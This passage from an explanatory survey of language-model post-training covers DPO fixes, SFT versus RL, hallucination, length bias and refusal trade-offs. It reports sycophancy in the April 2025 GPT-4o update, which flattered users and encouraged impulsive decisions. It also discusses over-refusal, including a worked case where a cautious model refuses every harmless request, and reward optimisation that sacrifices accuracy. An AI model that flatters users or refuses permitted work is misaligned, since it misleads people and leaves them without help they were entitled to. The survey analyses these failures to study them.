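Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would be less unlikely when DPO began to lower their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons against it with ChatGPT as the judge. After four rounds of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

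A more obvious fix is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss. But according to Cho and colleagues, with common settings the SFT term pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and the model may drift far from its starting point. They instead propose limiting how much the model can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. They prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the preferred response's probability can't fall below a fixed fraction of its original value as long as every training step reduces the new loss.

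In 2026 Mouiche and Bahi used Pythia-410M to compare several other repairs with their gate, which weakens the push on improbable rejected responses. DPO-Shift weakens the push on all rejected responses, while IPO and Cal-DPO train toward a fixed target instead of an ever larger gap.

| Method | Change in log-probability of preferred responses | Change for unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 |
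| SFT on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO with Mouiche and Bahi's gate | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the preferred responses here, although judges had liked its results in the original experiment. A fall in the probability of particular responses apparently doesn't have to make a model's answers worse. Cal-DPO did almost as well as the gate on preferred responses, so squeezing appears to be a fault of the standard DPO loss that several changes can fix. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, also from 2026, keeps the same loss but changes the optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into parameter updates.

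The gate can preserve DPO's advantage against rare failures. The version in the table responds to the average probability of a response's tokens (their geometric mean) and starts to close at around 0.1. For a ten-token answer such as "Yes, together they make a stronger cleaner", the average reaches 0.1 only when the whole answer's probability falls to one in ten billion. At one in 10,000, the average is still about 0.4, and DPO would push against the answer with nearly full force. Because the gate responds to the average, it would also do little about squeezing at the first word, where "Yes" may already be very unlikely.

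## Experiments comparing supplied answers with the model's own

RL uses bad answers and also trains the model on its own text, so we can't tell from RL's success which of the two matters. Researchers have separated them mainly by changing where the answers in SFT data come from. Their results suggest that several SFT weaknesses people blame on a lack of bad examples come from demonstrations that don't fit the model.

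### How correct answers can teach guessing

Yoav Goldberg (2023) describes an argument from a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose a demonstration answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to retrieve what it has stored. If not, the model may memorise this answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to name a plausible place even when it has no basis for the answer. Better demonstrations don't solve this, because the correct answer is the same whether or not the model knows it, and nobody knows exactly which facts the model has.

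Supplying a bad answer as well wouldn't help much. A preference pair that ranks "Hubbard County" above "Texas" still trains the model to produce a name it has no basis for. In RL the model has to answer for itself, and its guesses are usually wrong and score badly. But this only discourages guessing if the scores treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A guess that is right with probability $c$ then earns on average

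$$c - k(1-c), \qquad \text{which is positive only if } c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always scores better than "I don't know". With a penalty of $k=1$, guessing scores better only when the guess is more likely right than wrong, and with $k=4$, only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Goldberg proposed rewards along these lines but warned that they are hard to get right. He added that RL cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it, and suggested starting with SFT on such answers.

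Goldberg had earlier justified RL by its negative feedback. He still thought that was part of the reason, but considered guessing possibly more important.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They had the model answer each question in a large collection 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. By this test, 36% of the facts were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

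The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. When the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts then got 25.8% of test questions right, down from 37.5% at the earlier stopping point. Its accuracy on questions that the original model reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that weren't based on its knowledge.

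A later experiment points to a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a similar drop in Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts it had already learned, from 93% to 78%. They then trained the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names like "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes. Both kinds were new to the model, so if it were learning to guess, both should have reduced its accuracy equally. But training on a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts overwrite old ones that the model represents similarly.

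This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had. It is less relevant to Schulman's argument, because the test questions covered only facts the model knew, while his argument concerns questions it could never answer. On unfamiliar questions, Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues in which fine-tuned models imitated the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data, as Schulman's argument predicts.

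It also suggests a remedy, which Gekhman and colleagues tried. In a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43% to 36%. This was still plain SFT without any bad answers. But the researchers had to question the model extensively before they could write the demonstrations, and a model that knows different facts would need different demonstrations.

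A remedy that takes less work may help with the loss of known facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding even a small number of known facts late in training reduces hallucination.

### Fitting long answers to the model

Real demonstrations are longer and mix known facts with unknown ones. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preparing them, using the pretrained model Qwen3-4B and 3,468 prompts from a collection of crowd-written conversations. One method, FLAME, replaces human answers to factual questions with the model's own. A second starts from the model's own answers but removes claims that a fact-checking program can't support. A third keeps the human answers but removes every claim that the model fails to recall when asked about it in several ways. Each fine-tuned model then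 wrote biographies of 500 people, and the researchers checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Answers to factual questions in the SFT data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Model's own answers, unchecked (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Model's own answers, unsupported claims removed | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Human answers, claims the model can't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

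We would expect FLAME's result from the gradient of log loss. SFT moves each answer's probability towards its share of the demonstrations. An unfiltered sample of the model's own answers already matches the model's probabilities, so training on it changes nothing on average unless someone selects among the answers or edits them.

The last method reduced the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000. It also halved the number of supported claims, mainly because the model refused to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues report that almost all of these refusals involved people the ordinary SFT model had made things up about. But on a second test, the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

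### Guessing in current models

The latest production models have had far more training than SFT alone, and many still guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully correct, so a model that says "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise be wrong scores zero.

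In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm behind the benchmark, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. On the current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is somewhat more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

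So later training can nearly eliminate guessing on this test, but often doesn't. We can't tell from the rates whether the difference comes from the rewards, the demonstrations or something else. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

### Whether SFT generalises worse than RL

Schulman's argument is about facts, but people make a similar complaint about skills. The best-known version is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to the summary in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), SFT on correct expert demonstrations made a model perform worse when the inputs changed but the task's rules did not, while RL from the same starting point made it perform better.

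Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that such comparisons give SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on math and twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average math score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT they used one correct solution per problem, written either by the stronger model Qwen3-14B or by the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. With either dataset, SFT about matched RL on math but fell short of it on the other tasks. The solutions from the RL-trained model, which are closer to what the original model would write, worked better than those from Qwen3-14B.

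Some scores suggest that answer format is part of the problem. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%. A model that scores far below that is probably formatting its answers in a way the scoring program can't read, so the gap is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

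Hou and colleagues then increased the SFT data from one solution per problem to match RL, which had generated eight. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had found, SFT came close to RL on the other reasoning tasks. They then added about 98,000 solutions with *wrong* final answers to match the total number RL had generated. They used ordinary log loss on these too, which trains the model to make them more likely. SFT now matched RL, and it did better than RL when 10% of the solutions came from Qwen3-14B and the rest from the RL-trained model.

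They suggest that wrong solutions often contain correct steps, and they found that larger datasets include more of the rarely used solution methods. Whatever the reason, SFT matched RL here without any signal that an answer was bad. This shows that log loss can transfer that kind of general skill if the data is plentiful and close to the model. But most solutions in the best mixture came from a model that had already learned from its failures through RL, so the experiment doesn't show that developers could have skipped RL.

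### When training erases old abilities

A model can also generalise badly by losing abilities it had before. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse this with a model whose outputs are a mixture of an old kind and a new kind. Let $w$ be the old kind's share. In the simplest case, the two kinds don't overlap and the model has already learned each perfectly, so only $w$ can change. SFT on new examples alone then has the loss, up to a constant,

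$$L_{\text{SFT}}(w) = \log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This is 0.69 nats at $w=0.5$, 0.11 at $w=0.1$, and zero, its minimum, at $w=0$. Minimising it removes the old behaviour even though nothing was wrong with it. SFT removes dangerous behaviour by the same mechanism.

RL with a KL penalty corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, which measures the distance from the model to a target and not from the data to the model. If the old kind has a share $a$ in the target, the loss is

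$$L_{\text{RL}}(w) = w\log\frac{w}{a} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-a}$$

which is lowest at $w=a$, so the old behaviour keeps its intended share.

In this comparison, RL's target includes the old behaviour, but the SFT data doesn't. If $a$ were zero, the reverse KL divergence would be infinite for every $w$ above zero, and RL would have to discard the old behaviour too. If old examples make up 20% of the SFT data, SFT keeps the old behaviour at 20%. RL's practical advantage is that its penalty is measured relative to the starting model, so the target includes old behaviours without anyone having to collect examples of them.

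Training on correct demonstrations can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Liang and colleagues show this in a simplified setting where each answer has two possible meanings and each meaning has several wordings, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". SFT trains the model to copy the teacher's favourite wordings. If the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, the score of that favourite wording can rise so much that it becomes the highest-scoring answer on prompts where the other meaning is correct. RL rewards all correct wordings equally, so a model that starts without a preference among them doesn't develop one. Liang and colleagues prove that under these conditions SFT introduces errors on an old task that the model had mastered, while RL introduces none.

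Results for larger models are mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on math with SFT and with RL. SFT caused broad losses on other tasks, and it lowered every one of Gemma's scores outside math. RL also caused losses on some tasks, and the two models' scores often moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems. For Qwen, SFT beat RL on one difficult science test. All the demonstrations came from Qwen3-32B, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma's losses were greater because the demonstrations were less like its own answers. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times as high as the RL runs, which could account for some of the difference.

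Cheng and colleagues explain the losses in terms of solution strategies. In their theory, RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems and keeps the starting model's preferences among them. SFT strengthens only the strategies that the demonstrator happened to use. Performance on a new task drops when the task needs a strategy that training has suppressed, which can happen with either method.

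Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting while keeping the supplied answers and the log loss. They added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier version of the model. Accuracy on known facts then fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. The penalty also worked on Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, where it reduced the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering the quality of the chatbot's answers. None of the training text came from the model, and no example was marked as bad. Forgetting therefore seems to depend mostly on how far training moves the model's outputs, and training on the model's own answers is one way to limit that change.

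RL can also cause forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the training data in RL changes as the model does. Once all the model's sampled answers to a problem are right, that problem no longer contributes to the update, and the model can later lose the ability to solve it. Adding old successful answers back into training reduced this forgetting.

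### SFT on the model's own best answers

Rejection sampling is nearly a direct test of the two explanations, because it trains the model on its own answers but leaves out the bad ones.

In theory this should be enough. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt and $Z$ the probability that the model gives one of them. Correct answers that the model has sampled follow the distribution

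$$\pi_{\mathcal{C}}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{Z} \ \text{ if } y \in \mathcal{C}, \qquad \pi_{\mathcal{C}}(y) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Karan, Chen and Du (2026) show in *Finetuning with Sampling* that filtering a model's own samples for correctness gives the distribution closest to the original model among all those that contain only correct answers. Its KL divergence from the original is $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that the original model answers correctly. A model that is right one time in ten therefore has to move by at least 2.3 nats, and one that is right one time in 10,000 by at least 9.2. RL with a reward of one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones has the same optimum if its KL penalty is very weak, because equally rewarded answers keep their relative proportions. In that case, SFT on filtered samples and RL differ in how they reach the optimum, and RL's use of wrong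 answers affects how efficiently it does so.

Shen and colleagues found that training on successes alone can improve a model substantially. They collected the above-average answers from RL runs and used them, in random order, for SFT on the original models. Qwen2.5-3B rose from about 6% to 48% on logic puzzles, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from about 24% to 57% on programming problems. As in Hou and colleagues' experiment, the answers came from models that had also learned from failures during RL. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiment, the starting model supplied the answers, and training on successes alone was stable but ended with much worse performance than a method that also used the failures.

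Sampling also takes a lot of compute when a model rarely succeeds, because it needs $1/Z$ attempts on average to get one correct answer. Karan and colleagues avoid this by starting from an expert's answer. Their method repeatedly proposes a rewrite, rejects it if it no longer reaches the right result, and otherwise tends to accept it if the model assigns it a higher probability than the current version. The answer gradually becomes more like the model's own writing but keeps the expert's information. In an experiment with chemistry problems, the model did better at chemistry and kept more of its earlier ability after SFT on the rewritten answers than after SFT on the originals.

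Developers can also keep the answers unchanged but adjust how much each token counts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, give a token less weight if the model is unlikely to continue from it as the demonstration does. After identical RL training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 13.1% of logic-game problems when it had started from ordinary SFT and up to 38.3% when it had started from the weighted version. They also found that the SFT model with the best score before RL could have the worst score after it. A comparison that stops after SFT may therefore favour demonstrations that are a poor basis for RL.

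These experiments weaken the claim that SFT needs bad examples to teach skills well, because fitting good examples to the model brings much of the same benefit. They do little to show that SFT can prevent rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 tries and writes 64 answers to a prompt, there is a 99.4% chance that all 64 are acceptable and the filter removes nothing. The model then trains on a sample of its usual answers, which, as with FLAME, has no effect on average.

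### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a teacher model grades each token. The grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student has a 10% chance of starting its reply about bleach and vinegar with "Yes" and a 90% chance of starting with "No", and the teacher's probabilities are 0.1% and 99.9%, then "Yes" gets a grade of −4.6 and "No" a grade of +0.1. Training makes tokens with high grades more likely and tokens with low grades less likely, which on average reduces the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher.

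The method thus provides a strong negative signal without anyone labelling answers as bad. It also scores the student's text after an early mistake, where demonstrations offer no guidance and errors can compound. If on-policy distillation beats SFT on the teacher's answers, either feature could be the reason.

For rare failures, its average push can again be compared with those of the other methods. If a complete answer counts as one option with its own logit, and the student gives a failure the probability $p$ and the teacher gives it $t$, training lowers the failure's logit by

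$$p\left(\log\frac{p}{t} - D\right)$$

where $D$ is the reverse KL divergence, which is close to zero if student and teacher otherwise agree. With $p = 0.0001$ and a teacher that fails a hundred times less often, the push is about 0.0005, nearly five times that of SFT on another answer. As in RL, the factor $p$ remains. And if the teacher fails as often as the student, the push disappears.

Karan and colleagues' chemistry experiment included a variant of this method in which the teacher is the same model with the expert's answer in its prompt. This variant did worse at chemistry and at preserving earlier abilities than SFT on the rewritten expert answers. In that case, training on good answers close to the model's own writing helped more than token-by-token criticism, though the experiment measured reasoning skill and not the rate of any rare failure.

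## Experiments on answer length and other trade-offs

Developers can use preference data to rank a short answer against a thorough one, but they rarely collected it for that purpose. Early preference training made answers longer as a side effect, and much of the work since has been an attempt to undo this.

### How much of the early gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B models with RL on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and AI-generated pairs of chatbot replies (RLCD). To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after RL within each range. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length and peaked at a target of 120 to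 250 tokens, depending on the dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens after SFT, after RL | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against SFT, RL with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against SFT, RL with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

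The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate because few answers from the two models had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers to about 120 tokens, the share was 15%. The judges were AI models, which may also favour long answers.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length formula wrote 118 tokens on average and beat SFT 56% of the time, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptively to reach the target length.

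Some of the win rates that made SFT look inadequate may therefore have measured answer length, which developers could also have increased by fine-tuning on longer demonstrations. Judges only slightly preferred longer answers in all three datasets, but the reward models relied heavily on length. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When the researchers balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

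### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

If judges favour long answers, a win rate confuses length with quality. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, had this problem. It has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for length by fitting a formula to the judge's choices:

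$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(q + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + d_x\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's advantage in quality, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge, and $d_x$ allows for the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives the controlled win rate. For example, if two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 0.8 and one model's answers are always longer by $s$, that model wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

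Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because they left out something useful. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

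Human votes depend on length too. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the model behind the site's rankings and found that length had the largest effect of the style features. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Newer leaderboards, including the one in Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, make similar corrections.

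These corrections don't show how long an answer ought to be. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that length may correlate with quality, for instance when a longer answer explains its reasoning, and a regression on votes cannot separate the two. The right correction also varies by task. LMArena went back to uncorrected rankings for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

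### Taking length out of the reward

To change what a model learns, developers have to change the reward rather than just correct a leaderboard, and they can easily overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a concise right answer, which both averaged under 200 words, and a padded right answer of about 480 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the padded right answer to the wrong answer as often as it prefers the concise right answer to the wrong answer.

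None of the five did. An older model usually preferred the padded right answers to wrong ones, but it did no better than chance when the right answers were concise. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. These models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one.

Fein and colleagues reduce length bias by editing the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. In the older model, this reduced the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell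 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Adjusting the training data can also help. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reweighting the comparisons by length alone and retraining the reward model improved its accuracy on hard examples.

The reward model's accuracy may still not predict how a chatbot trained on it will behave. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with RL on a current reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token to shorten answers. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, also fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed the same. RL without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the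 penalty caused both changes.

Hedging probably links length to confidence. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models also give lower scores to answers that contain them. Fein and colleagues found that adding such a phrase to right answers lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The length penalty was meant to trade thoroughness for brevity, but it also reduced caution and accuracy.

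Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such an outcome, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. With the same reward model, correction and test results, training can improve one starting model and harm another. Developers therefore have to train a model, or at least select among its answers with the corrected reward, and then check qualities other than length. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

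### Length penalties for reasoning models

When a program can check the final answer, the reward can state exactly how much accuracy a saved token is worth. In one experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters earned 1 point for solving a math problem and lost 0.005 points per token. After 50 steps of RL, its answers to grade-school problems had shrunk from 78 to 29 tokens and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. This looks like a failure, but the average reward had risen:

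$$0.539 - 0.005 \times 78.4 = 0.15, \qquad 0.356 - 0.005 \times 29.4 = 0.21$$

The reward gave 200 tokens the same weight as a correct answer, and RL moved the model in the direction this weighting favoured. RL settled the trade-off, but few users would choose that weighting.

Long reasoning leaves more room for shortening. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and compared several rewards on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

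| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Correctness, with a length penalty on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
| Correctness, with a fixed brevity bonus for right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Correctness, with an adaptive bonus for right answers (ACOER) | 88.4% | 2,134 |

RL that rewarded only correctness shortened the reasoning by about a quarter. A length penalty on every answer worked at first, with 86.8% accuracy and 3,279 tokens after 400 steps, but the model then began giving answers too short to solve the problems.

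Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO scales rewards. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every answer in the group is wrong and a wrong answer of length $\ell_i$ earns $-\beta \ell_i$. Its scaled reward is then

$$\frac{-\beta \ell_i + \beta \bar\ell}{\beta s_\ell} = \frac{\bar\ell - \ell_i}{s_\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $s_\ell$ its standard deviation. The penalty size $\beta$ cancels out, so even a tiny penalty trains the model strongly towards shorter failures on problems it can't solve, which are often the ones that need more reasoning.

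This explains how a small penalty can have a large effect, but it may not explain all the experiments. Runs with penalties as small as 0.01 on wrong answers also collapsed, yet the reward formula printed for those runs gives *longer* wrong answers a higher reward. Either the formula has a sign error or something else caused those collapses. One of the two runs with no penalty on wrong answers also collapsed.

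ACOER gives a brevity bonus only for right answers and measures length against a moving average for the model's own right answers. The bonus grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points. In effect, the developers put accuracy first, and training determines how much shorter the reasoning can get. On the easiest problems, the model used 603 tokens instead of 2,814 with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest, it used 3,986 instead of 8,404, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, a difference of about five problems. This loss doesn't show in the average, and the results come from one small model.

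*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways other researchers handle the balance. One method gradually lowers the token limit during RL, and the other adjusts the penalty according to how often the model solves each problem.

### Helpfulness against caution

A chatbot that refuses every question about chemicals will never give a dangerous answer about bleach, but it also can't help someone clean a bathroom. Its rate of unsafe answers means little without its rate of over-refusal, the share of harmless requests it refuses. XSTest, a widely used test set from 2023, therefore combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

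Choosing whether to answer or refuse a request is like choosing whether to guess or say "I don't know". If a model earns 1 point for answering a harmless request, loses $k$ points for answering a harmful one and earns nothing for refusing, then answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of harm, $h$, is below $1/(1+k)$. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 borderline requests, 600 have a 2% chance of being harmful, 300 have a 20% chance and 100 have a 70% chance, so on average 142 are harmful.

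| Cost of a harmful answer, $k$ | Model refuses when $h$ is above | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 3% |
| 9 | 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 99 | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Changing $k$ lowers one kind of error and raises the other. To reduce both, the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, for example by learning that most people who ask about mixing cleaners want to avoid an accident.

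In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments with reward models, adding helpfulness comparisons improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness. Scoring each answer by the low end of its estimated score range nearly halved the jailbreak failures, with little loss of helpfulness.

SFT can move a model along a similar curve. For example, it led Becker and colleagues' model to make fewer unsupported claims but refuse more often. The proportion of refusals in the demonstrations is a rough substitute for $k$, but developers have to find the right proportion by trial and error.

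### GPT-4o in April 2025

Developers train production models on several reward signals at once, and the relative weights of those signals set the balance between qualities. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

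OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Such changes can still lead to flattery when combined. Suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and three separate changes each favour the flattering one by 0.4. The candid answer stays ahead with any one of these changes, but with all three it falls behind by 0.2, and RL starts to favour flattery.

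OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial could hardly have been an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

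This failure occurred in the later stage, even though training gave some answers lower rewards than others. People rated the flattering answers highly at the time, much as the customers of the college-application chatbot preferred not to read about grants. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the claim that the new reward contributed rests on the company's early assessment.

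### Stances that form during SFT

The GPT-4o episode suggests that the last stage decides the balance, but a study of political and moral questions points the other way. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model's stances on contested topics form. They used prompts from people in 75 countries to write 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At regular points during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

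They first trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with SFT on either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and this probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supporting answer by 0.15.

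The difference comes from the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. Although nobody had chosen these datasets to teach political stances, SFT moved the models towards the proportions in their demonstrations, just as it would copy a 60/40 split between short and thorough answers.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further on two standard preference datasets, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supporting answer by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which is more than training on Alpaca had changed the answers on immigration. DPO's shifts on the three topics listed were at most 0.13. They report "minimal to no value drift" at this stage, which fits their DPO results better than their PPO and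 SimPO results.

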